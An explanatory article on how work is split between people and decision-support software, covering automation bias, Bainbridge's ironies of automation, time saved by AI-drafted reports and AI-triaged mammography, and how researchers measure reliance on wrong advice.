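# Dividing decisions between people and machines: when automation frees time and when it weakens oversight

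## What does it mean to divide a decision between a person and a machine?

Banks, hospitals, courts and airlines now give part of many decisions to software and leave the rest to a person. This software, called a decision support system, gathers or analyses information, ranks options or recommends one, while a person keeps the formal right to decide. Psychologists and engineers have asked since the mid-twentieth century how best to split the work, a problem they call function allocation. Automating the routine part can save time and prevent slips, but it can also lead people to approve recommendations without checking them.

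When a small business applies to a bank for a loan, someone or something has to collect its bank statements, tax returns and credit history, and use them to estimate how likely it is to repay. The next step is to decide whether to approve the loan, refuse it, or offer a smaller sum. The bank then sends a letter and releases any money it has agreed to lend. A loan officer or software can do all of this, or they can divide the work in many ways. For example, the software might pull the records and compute a risk score, while the officer reads both and decides. They can also split a single step, as when the software reads the accounts and the officer telephones the owner to ask why income fell in March.

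### Fitts's list

The best-known early answer to how people and machines should divide work comes from air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) advised an American aviation board on the roles people should have in future control systems. It summarized its comparison of human and machine abilities in eleven statements.

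| People do better at | Machines do better at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
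| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the Fitts list is a rule for automating whatever the machine does better and leaving the rest to the person. For the loan, software would do the arithmetic, and an officer would handle unusual cases and make the final judgement. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list as a fair approximation of how automation proceeds in practice.

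The list has two weaknesses as a guide to design. First, the boundary between human and machine strengths moves. Fitts and colleagues wrote only of "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. A modern credit score, for example, is an induction from thousands of past loans, but the list assigns induction to people. Second, the list compares people and machines task by task, as though handing over one task left the others unchanged. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher whom de Winter and Dodou count among the list's critics, argued that a computer's strength does not simply replace a human weakness but gives the person new strengths and weaknesses, often unplanned. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that making the list had been a trap.

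The rest of the 1951 report is more careful than its famous table. It describes four possible roles for people: none at all, monitoring an automatic system, performing certain critical functions within a semi-automatic one, and keeping primary control with the help of better data and displays. Fitts and colleagues considered people poorly suited to monitoring because they grow bored and inattentive during long quiet spells, and because a controller cannot decide sensibly in an emergency without having followed the traffic up to that moment. They suggested that machines should generally monitor people, the reverse of the usual proposal. They also noted that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some manual flying skill.

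### Stages, levels and cases

Fitts's list sorts abilities, while *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts the work itself into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In the bank, these stages are collecting the records, scoring the risk, choosing between approval and refusal, and paying out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

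For the later stages they use a ten-level scale, which goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978:

1. The machine gives no help.
2. It lays out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to object, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
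8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it.
10. It decides and acts with no person involved.

A loan program that displays "refuse" on the officer's screen works at level 4. If one click on that screen also sends the refusal letter, it works at level 5. At level 6, the officer's silence counts as consent, so the formal right to decide becomes little more than a chance to object.

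Because each stage has its own setting, the statement that "a human makes the final decision" describes only a small part of the arrangement. An officer might decide without a recommendation but still depend on software for everything they know about the applicant. If the program that assembles the file leaves out a tax return, the officer decides without it.

These arrangements all divide the decision by stage, with the machine and the person each doing part of the work on every application. A bank can also divide the work by case. Under selective referral, the machine decides the clear applications alone and sends the rest to an officer, who handles each of them in full. An officer who works on one stage of every application has some chance of noticing any mistake, though perhaps only a few minutes to do it. Selective referral allows more time for each case, but the officer never sees mistakes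 in the cases the machine decides. Forged accounts, for example, may look tidier than honest ones and so count as clear. The risk of missing such mistakes therefore depends largely on how the bank sets the threshold for "clear", and on whether anyone checks a sample of the applications the machine decides.

Many real arrangements combine the two, since a referred application usually arrives with the machine's score attached.

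### Naming the errors

When a machine makes a recommendation, it is either right or wrong, and the person either goes along with it or does not.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Machine is right** | Sound reliance | Under-reliance: good advice goes to waste |
| **Machine is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error goes through | The person catches the error |

The lower row gives the detection rate, a common measure of review, which is the share of the machine's errors that a human reviewer catches. It has to be read together with the upper row, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would have a perfect detection rate but would be no use to the bank, having also rejected every correct recommendation.

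Over-reliance takes two forms. A commission error means acting on wrong advice, as when an officer refuses a sound business because the software labelled it high-risk. An omission error means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot who lets the aircraft drift from its planned altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter shows the discrepancy.

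In a negative consultation, a form of over-reliance, a person first answers correctly but switches to a wrong answer after seeing the machine's advice. Researchers can observe this only if they know the person's first answer.

Two tendencies, automation bias and complacency, lie behind the errors. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. Complacency is monitoring a machine less closely than its chance of error warrants. An officer who reads contrary evidence and discounts it because of the score shows automation bias. One who stops opening the files shows complacency. The two overlap, since someone who never looks also ends up giving the output too much weight. People can also give a machine's output too little weight. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen a program err then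 ignore it even though it outperforms them.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. An officer may distrust a machine's score and follow it anyway because the bank expects it. The paper also distinguishes reliance from appropriate reliance, which requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate machine will get good results, and nobody could distinguish that person from a careful reviewer until the machine is wrong.

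The table also assumes that somebody can eventually tell whether the machine was right. When the bank grants a loan, it learns after some years whether the borrower repaid, but when it refuses one, it never learns whether the borrower would have repaid. Some choices also have no single right answer, even in principle. Offering this business a smaller loan and asking for a guarantor may both be defensible on the evidence. The machine's recommendation can still sway the officer in such a case, but "over-reliance" no longer describes that influence.

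### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument that the division of labour can itself cause these failures. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck. The plants divided control between automatic equipment, which ran the process in normal conditions, and an operator, who took over in abnormal ones. Bainbridge used "irony" in a precise sense, which Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, restate as a solution that increases the problem it should reduce.

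In this argument, the designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to suit a person or to fit together, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them. They amount to watching the automatic system and stepping in when it fails.

An operator needs skill to step in, but skill fades when a machine takes over the task that exercised it. This loss is called deskilling. An expert operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, whereas a novice overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that after months of watching, the expert may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often, and they come to understand how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result.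 Operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a time when they have had little recent practice.

The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

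Watching a machine is no easier. Drawing on earlier research on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that people can keep up effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

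Monitoring a computer also poses a logical problem, more basic than the problem of attention. The plant's managers installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and now they ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. The computer works faster and takes in more variables than a person can follow, so the operator cannot retrace its calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was too weak for the task, it is hard to see why it should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

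An automated plant may therefore look safer in its early years than it will later, because the first people to monitor it are its former manual operators, who still have skills their successors may lack. The most successful systems may also need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly ever have to step in. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. Some three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and found that machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

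The argument that operators lack a current picture of the process is weaker for a bank, because a loan officer has time to read the file, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. The argument about practice applies better. If software decides all the ordinary applications, the officer sees only unusual ones and may gradually lose the sense of what an ordinary one looks like. Feedback is also slower than in a plant, where gauges respond within minutes, because a bad loan may take years to become apparent.

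### What oversight needs

Human oversight is a person's ability to notice when a machine is wrong and to correct or stop it. This requires knowledge, independent judgement, time and the authority to refuse, so the formal right to decide is not enough.

The person needs to know about the work, the case and the machine. A loan officer, for example, has to understand lending, know something about the applicant, and know where the machine's score tends to go wrong, such as for people with irregular incomes, because its data include few of them.

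Independent judgement means that the officer can reach a view that does not simply repeat the score. One procedure meant to protect it, commit-first review, has the person record an answer before seeing the machine's. Independent judgement also needs a basis, such as information the software lacks, and this partly answers Bainbridge's impossible task. An officer who works from the same figures as the software, and interprets them less accurately, has little to add. One who has visited the premises or telephoned the owner may be worse on average and still be right to overrule the score when that extra information matters. Bainbridge added that if the person has to examine the machine's reasoning in detail, the computer must use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if these are not the most efficient.

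Time to check a recommendation is the condition of oversight that an organisation can most easily remove without changing any rule. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in the Gaza war to produce lists of potential targets. They cite evidence that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target. They call this wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than automation bias, because people without time to verify a recommendation cannot be said to have weighed the evidence badly.

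Reviewers may lack the authority in practice to overrule a machine, even where the rules grant it. They may see an error and still let it through because overruling the machine would put them at professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think tools that predict reoffending were especially reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. They also describe doctors in the United States who prescribe against NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse. These doctors may be flagged as "overprescribers", which puts their reputations and possibly their licences at stake.

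### A shortcut, or too much trust

Suppose the officer has the knowledge, time and authority, and can find evidence against the score. If the officer still follows a wrong score, part of the explanation must be how people treat machines. Jovchevski and colleagues find two explanations in the research.

The cognitive-heuristic account explains automation bias as a mental shortcut. People rely on a recommendation because doing so takes less effort than searching and cross-checking. The officer may therefore accept the software's answer without thinking the software especially clever. This account comes from research on pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. It also covers cases where the software gives no alert, since taking that to mean nothing is wrong saves effort too.

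According to the overtrust account, the fault lies in a mistaken belief that the machine is more capable than it is. People may believe this because of the machine's reputation or because it has served them well before. The machine's opacity and a workplace that discourages challenges can both add to the effect. Overtrust can also lead people to stop checking, but unlike the shortcut, it explains why a person may look at contrary evidence, understand it, and still follow the machine.

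Jovchevski and colleagues use that difference to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, which they consider negligence, a person follows the machine without consulting evidence that was within reach. In the strong form, the person considers the evidence but still defers, which they see as a surrender of judgement. Their example of the strong form is a loan officer assessing a business whose owner has an irregular but legitimate income. The officer thinks the business is probably creditworthy, but without much confidence, and the software labels it high-risk. The officer knows that the software's data underrepresent people who live from gig work, yet defers to it, citing good general experience with the system.

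Deferring to the software may, however, be sensible. Suppose an officer working alone gives the right yes-or-no answer on 70 per cent of applications, the software does so on 85 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 1,000 applications they will disagree on 360. The software will be right in 255 of those and the officer in 105. An officer who always defers will therefore have 105 negative consultations and 255 corrections, so always deferring makes sense for an officer who cannot tell the two groups apart.

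Jovchevski and colleagues reply that the officer's confidence doesn't matter. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and they would test this by checking whether the joint decisions are correct. Using this as a general test requires care, because the arithmetic above shows that a sound policy can produce many individual errors, and one wrong outcome cannot establish a bias. Their loan example is more persuasive than the general reply, because the officer in it can tell the groups apart. The applicant belongs to a kind that the software is known to handle poorly, so a good average record is weak evidence about that case.

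The two accounts also lead to different remedies. If officers take a shortcut, the bank can put the contrary evidence where they cannot avoid seeing it, or make checking quicker. Neither change would help the officer in the example, who had already seen the evidence. It would be more promising to show that officer, next to the score, how accurate the score has been for applicants with irregular incomes.

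## How much time does automating routine work save?

Organisations often give routine work to a machine in order to save time. For a single task, the saving is:

> time saved = unaided time − checking time − (share redone × time to redo it)

Suppose a doctor needs 10 minutes to write a report unaided. Software now drafts the reports, and the doctor spends 3 minutes checking each draft. One draft in five is so poor that the doctor spends another 10 minutes writing the report again. This rewriting adds an average of 2 minutes per report, so the doctor saves 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 minutes per report. If each check takes 8 minutes, the doctor saves nothing, even though four drafts in five are usable.

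The doctor can notice an error only while checking, so saving time on checking reduces scrutiny. The formula doesn't fully show this tradeoff, because a doctor who checks less closely also finds fewer drafts to redo, which reduces the last term as well as the checking time. Suppose 25 of every 100 drafts contain a serious error. The doctor in the example catches 20 of them, while a colleague who skims each draft for a minute catches 5.

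| | Doctor who checks | Colleague who skims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes per check | 3 | 1 |
| Faulty drafts caught and redone, per 100 reports | 20 | 5 |
| Faulty reports sent out, per 100 reports | 5 | 20 |
| Minutes saved per report | 5 | 8.5 |

Measured by time alone, the colleague looks much more productive. Over 100 reports, skimming saves another 350 minutes but lets through another 15 errors, or one for about every 23 minutes saved. A hospital might accept that for appointment reminders, but probably wouldn't for heart reports. Anyone who measures time saved also needs a way to count errors that doesn't depend on the reviewer noticing them.

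### Checking a machine's draft

An echocardiogram is an ultrasound scan of the heart. Usually a sonographer, a specialist in taking these scans, drafts the report, and a cardiologist corrects and signs it. The AI ECHO INSIGHT trial, which researchers at the American health-care provider Kaiser Permanente presented in November 2026, tested whether AI could write the draft instead. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), the plan was to divide 1,200 patients' past scans at random into three groups. AI drafted the reports in one group, sonographers in another and cardiologists in the third. A cardiologist who did not know where the draft came from then finalised each report.

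Cardiologists took an average of 4.6 minutes to finalise an AI draft, 46 per cent less than the estimated 8.5 minutes they need to write a report from scratch, according to O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster*. However, Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist who took no part in the trial, told *Medical News Today* that many cardiologists start from a sonographer's draft. Reviewing a sonographer's draft took an average of 282 seconds and reviewing an AI draft took 274, so AI saved the cardiologist 8 seconds. Any much larger saving in an ordinary clinic would be in the sonographer's time.

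The trial measured accuracy by how often the cardiologist made a "substantial change" to the draft. Cardiologists made such changes to 50.6 per cent of AI drafts and 49.7 per cent of human ones, close enough to meet the trial's criterion for comparable accuracy. A change to any one of 15 measurements counted, even a one-grade change in the severity of a leaking valve. That probably explains how cardiologists could change half the drafts and still finish in under five minutes, since most would have been correcting a few items rather than rewriting the report.

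The overall rate also hides some differences. AI drafts did about as well as sonographers' drafts but worse than cardiologists'. They were better on the heart's pumping function and worse on aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Tadwalkar pointed out that understating the narrowing in a report could delay a valve replacement, yet the overall rate counts that error the same as a minor one.

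A more basic problem is that the measure depends on the reviewer. If a cardiologist overlooks an error in a draft, the trial counts the draft as accurate. In the example above, the software would look better when reviewed by the colleague who skims and changes 5 per cent of drafts than by the doctor who checks and changes 20 per cent. The trial also found that reports finalised from AI drafts agreed more closely with the patients' historical reports, but those may have been wrong. The registered plan included a stronger standard, a comparison with the consensus of several cardiologists.

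Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, reports that the cardiologists could not tell AI drafts from human ones. This made the comparison fair, because they could not judge the AI drafts more leniently or harshly. But the 274-second figure may not hold in ordinary use, where cardiologists will know that a machine wrote the draft and may check it more or less closely.

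A good draft does not necessarily save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They rated the drafts' quality at an average of 4.86, on a scale where 5 stood for their own usual standard, and changed only about 8 per cent of the content. They found one minor problem and nothing that threatened a patient's safety, but they did not report saving significant time. The paper calls this an "accountability paradox": physicians cannot delegate their clinical responsibility, so they have to verify the whole draft however good it is. In terms of the formula, the share redone was small, but checking took nearly all the time that drafting had saved. This evidence is thin because it is based on three physicians' impressions rather than measured times.

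Junior radiologists did save time in *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), a prospective study of chest X-rays. One group edited AI-drafted reports, while the other wrote reports unaided. The first group worked faster, including on complex images with three or more findings, and its reports scored higher for quality (4.37 against 4.11). Two differences from the physicians' case may explain the time saved. Junior radiologists are probably slow when they write unaided, so they have more time to save. They can also check a draft against an image already in front of them, whereas checking a report on a long illness may mean going back through the patient's records.

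### Removing a second reading

Drafting saves time only if checking a case is quicker than doing it. Another approach has one person do the full work and uses the machine to decide whether a second person needs to repeat it. This is a form of selective referral, and the best evidence for it comes from breast screening.

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Double reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues. But it takes twice as many readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

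The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which examinations needed a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every woman's images without AI. In the other group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

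The software's makers had calibrated the scores so that each score went to about a tenth of examinations. Of every 100 women, about 90 therefore had one reading and 10 had two, making 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45 per cent. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report an actual cut of 44.2 per cent. Both groups had slightly more readings than this arithmetic predicts, mainly because the totals include consensus meetings, at which two radiologists look again at a difficult case.

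Removing so many second readings might be safe because of where the trial set the threshold. In earlier studies of the same software, 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found by screening were in examinations with a score of 10. The trial kept the second radiologist for the tenth of women who were likely to have most of the cancers.

A radiologist still read every image and could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but Lång and colleagues had the radiologists read each image without these marks before switching them on. The radiologists also had instructions to recall women in the top 1 per cent of risk for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

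| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Doctors find them without the radiologist's help, so they provide an independent count of errors, which AI ECHO INSIGHT lacked, although some are new tumours that nobody could have seen on the earlier image. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, which was 338 of 420 in the AI-supported group and 262 of 355 in the control group. Specificity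 is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the main result of MASAI, which concerns interval cancers. Lång and colleagues had designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. This design suits a procedure that is attractive mainly because it takes less work and otherwise needs only to be about as good. They set the margin at 20 per cent more interval cancers, taking the lower workload into account. At the control group's rate, that would be about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

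The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the control rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial met its goal. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the result is compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. *AI support in breast cancer screening*, a statement from Lund University, which ran the trial, nevertheless lists the 12 per cent difference among the method's benefits.

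The evidence that AI support found more cancers at screening is stronger, since chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 338 against 262, but it is harder to say how much the extra detection helped the women. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have similar numbers of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI-supported group when interval cancers are included. Later diagnoses in the control group, after the follow-up ended, would probably have closed some of that gap. Some of the extra cancers may also never have caused harm. Finding those is overdiagnosis, which raises sensitivity just as much as finding a dangerous tumour does. Hernström and colleagues report somewhat reassuring results, as most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the least aggressive kind of pre-invasive cancer did not increase. But Sánchez (2026),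 in *Augmentation or erosion*, notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial also cannot show which part of the procedure produced the gain. The AI-supported group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the risk scores, the marks on the images and the instruction to recall the highest-risk women. A clinic that adopted only the single reading would be using a procedure that MASAI did not test. The result might also differ where the two radiologists read independently, as they do in Norway. In this part of Sweden, the second radiologist sees the first one's assessment.

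Routine programmes elsewhere have had similar results, though not in randomised trials. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI support in Denmark cut the reading workload by 33.5 per cent. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 examinations, and false alarms fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent.

### From readings to hours

Lång and colleagues counted readings rather than minutes, and readings are short. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, examined 438,484 readings from Norway's national programme. The median reading took 25 seconds, and the mean was 41 seconds.

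MASAI's AI-supported group had 48,444 fewer readings than the control group. This saved about 550 hours at the Norwegian mean reading time, or about 810 hours at one minute per reading, the cautious figure Hovda and colleagues used in their estimates. They count 1,260 hours as a radiologist's working year, so the saving was roughly half of one radiologist's year in a trial that took about 20 months and screened more than 100,000 women. The actual saving may be smaller, because the omitted readings were of lower-risk images, which may take less time than average.

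Hovda and colleagues estimated how much work AI would save if it replaced one of the two radiologists who read each woman's screening mammograms in Norway. Reading these mammograms makes up 9 per cent of radiologists' work at the country's breast centres, so halving it would free 4.5 per cent. The rest of their work includes examining women with symptoms, attending consensus meetings and assessing women recalled after screening.

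Recalls can use up the saving, because each one takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. If the recall rate in Norway rose from 3.2 to 5.5 per cent, the extra assessments would take 4.6 working years, more than the 3.3 AI had freed. The effect in MASAI was much smaller. The AI-supported group had 83 more recalls than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance, and at an hour each they would take 83 of the 550 to 810 hours saved. Hospitals also have to install the software, test it locally and keep checking its quality, often with the help of the same radiologists. Hovda and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of AI in screening may be helping to find cancers rather than saving time.

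### A tool that people do not use

A tool that saves time on each case saves little overall if people seldom use it. If a clinic trains its staff to use a tool and they stop using it a month later, the clinic has still paid for the training but saves no more time.

The TRICORDER trial shows that little may change when a hospital or clinic simply supplies a tool. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 British general practices to carry on as usual or to receive AI-enabled stethoscopes and training. The device records the heart's sounds and electrical activity for 15 seconds, and software then indicates whether the patient has signs of a weak heartbeat, an irregular rhythm or valve disease. The trial measured diagnoses rather than time saved, but clinicians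 have to use a tool for it to improve either.

The 96 practices with the stethoscope had about 702,000 registered patients. Over the trial's 12 months of follow-up, 972 clinicians used it for 12,725 examinations, an average of 13 each, or about one a month. These practices diagnosed heart failure no more often than those without the device (rate ratio 0.94, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). A recording takes only 15 seconds, so the low use probably had more to do with how the device fitted into an appointment than with the recording time.

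Kelshiker and colleagues also found that clinicians detected all three conditions more often in patients they examined with the stethoscope. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between practices, because clinicians chose which patients to examine with it and may have picked those they already suspected of having heart disease. Still, if the device does help, most of the 702,000 patients had no chance to benefit from it.

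### Where the freed time goes

When a tool does save time, someone decides how to use it. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, expects the time MASAI saved to go to complex cases. He calls this highly relevant in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), because radiologists with expertise in breast imaging are scarce. The cardiologist Karishma Patwa, whom O'Sullivan quotes on AI ECHO INSIGHT, thinks faster reporting could let a department read more scans and shorten its backlog. A hospital could also give the time to patients, for example by having a radiologist explain a result in person. MASAI's planned outcomes did not include how radiologists used the time, so its 44 per cent figure is not evidence for any one of these uses over the others.

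How a hospital uses the saved time affects how well people check. If the Swedish hospital had spent all of it on the remaining readings, each could have lasted about 32 seconds longer, assuming the Norwegian mean of 41 seconds, and radiologists reading alone would have had nearly twice as long for each image. If the hospital instead screens more women or employs fewer radiologists, each reading stays as short as before, and only one radiologist looks at the images of nine women in ten.

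When AI drafts the reports, the time pressure falls on the checking. A cardiologist who writes reports in 8.5 minutes can finish seven in an hour, and one who finalises AI drafts in 4.6 minutes can finish thirteen. A department with a long backlog may well start to expect thirteen. But 4.6 minutes is an average. A clear scan with a good draft takes less time, and a case where the draft and the images disagree may take much longer. If the schedule allows 4.6 minutes for every report, a cardiologist who falls behind can catch up only by shortening some checks. Shortening the long checks saves the most time, but those are the ones most likely to reveal an error.

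## How often do people follow wrong advice?

Published rates at which people follow a machine's wrong advice range from under 4 per cent to about 65 per cent. Some of that spread comes from differences between tasks and people, but much of it comes from how researchers calculate the rates, since the same set of decisions can produce several very different ones.

Suppose a doctor checks 1,000 X-rays for fractures. The doctor alone is right on 80 per cent of them, and decision support software is right on 90 per cent. Their mistakes are unrelated, so the doctor alone would be right on 80 of the 100 X-rays that the software gets wrong. After seeing the software's answers, the doctor is right on 95 per cent of the X-rays that the software gets right, but on only 40 of the 100 it gets wrong.

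| Correct answers | Software right (900) | Software wrong (100) | All 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor alone | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Doctor with software | 855 | 40 | 895 |
| Software alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |

With the software, the doctor's overall accuracy rises from 80 to 89.5 per cent, but accuracy on the cases the software gets wrong halves. The total shows 95 more correct answers but not the 40 new mistakes. The doctor with software also does slightly worse than the software alone, because the doctor catches 40 of its errors but rejects 45 of its correct answers.

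The overall gain depends on how accurate the software is for the patients it is used on. If it were right on only 70 per cent of young children's X-rays, and the doctor relied on it as much as before, the doctor's accuracy for those children would be 78.5 per cent, slightly lower than without the software.

### What researchers count

If doctors give an answer before seeing the software's, researchers can count negative consultations, in which a doctor changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. There are 40 in the example, because the doctor was right at first on 80 of the X-rays that the software got wrong, but right at the end on only 40 of them. That is 4 per cent of all decisions, 40 per cent of those where the software was wrong, and 50 per cent of those where the software was wrong and the doctor was right at first. Two researchers could therefore report 4 per cent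 and 50 per cent for the same behaviour. In a doctoral thesis on automation bias, Goddard chose negative consultations as the main measure because they capture the bias more directly than accuracy scores do.

Another method compares people who receive wrong advice with people who receive none. In the example, the doctor's error rate on the 100 difficult X-rays rises from 20 per cent without advice to 60 per cent with wrong advice. People don't have to give an answer before seeing the advice, because a separate group can do the task unaided. An experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* used this method with 169 volunteers who classified tissue samples. On the ten samples that tested the effect of a biased AI, volunteers with the AI made an average of 2.21 errors, compared with 0.69 for volunteers without it. The unaided group is needed because people misclassify some of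 these samples even without the AI, so not all 2.21 errors can be attributed to it.

Some researchers instead compare accuracy after wrong advice with accuracy after right advice, which gives a larger number. The doctor in the example scores 95 per cent with right advice and 40 per cent with wrong advice, a difference of 55 points. The doctor scores 80 per cent unaided, so 40 of those points are harm from wrong advice and 15 are benefit from right advice.

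Researchers can also count how often people switch to the machine's answer when the two disagree. The doctor and the software disagree on 260 X-rays, and the doctor switches on 175 of them, or 67 per cent. Of those switches, 135 correct a mistake, so the high rate doesn't by itself show heavy over-reliance. Goddard cites an experiment by Stephan Dreiseitl and Michael Binder in which physicians changed their diagnosis in 24 per cent of the cases where the software disagreed with it. The switching rate measures the software's influence, but researchers also need to know whether the physician or the software was right in each case to tell if that influence did harm.

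### From flight simulators to hospitals

Much of the early research on automation bias was about aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task, in which they watched gauges and responded to events. Some students had a computer that also monitored the gauges and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right.

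When the computer failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the computer on the same events. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

The result on missed events is especially convincing because the students without the computer missed only 3 per cent of them, so the events were easy to see. The students with the computer missed 41 per cent, and nearly all of those misses were omission errors that came with having it. It is less clear how well this applies to professionals, because students in a laboratory have little to lose from a mistake and these students had not spent years learning to read the gauges.

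Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 papers in 2012, and *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* quotes their conclusion that the same effect was "fairly robust and generic" across fields. In the medical studies that counted negative consultations, the rate was 6 to 11 per cent. The reviewers also pooled the results of a few health-care experiments and found that wrong advice made a wrong decision 26 per cent more likely. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who is wrong on 20 per cent of cases unaided would be wrong on about 25 per cent with bad advice, a much smaller effect than in the flight simulator. The average covers tasks as different as reading heart traces and prescribing drugs, so it is a poor guide to any one of them.

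Reviewers have disagreed about whether people over-rely on machines mainly when they are doing several things at once, as they were in the flight task. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. On this view, a pilot who is busy steering stops checking whatever the computer monitors.

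Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias among people who had only one task. These people were typically making a diagnosis rather than monitoring a system, and the machine's answer was hard to check, which Lyell and Coiera call high verification complexity. They concluded that the bias is associated with the mental effort a decision demands, whether that effort comes from one task or several.

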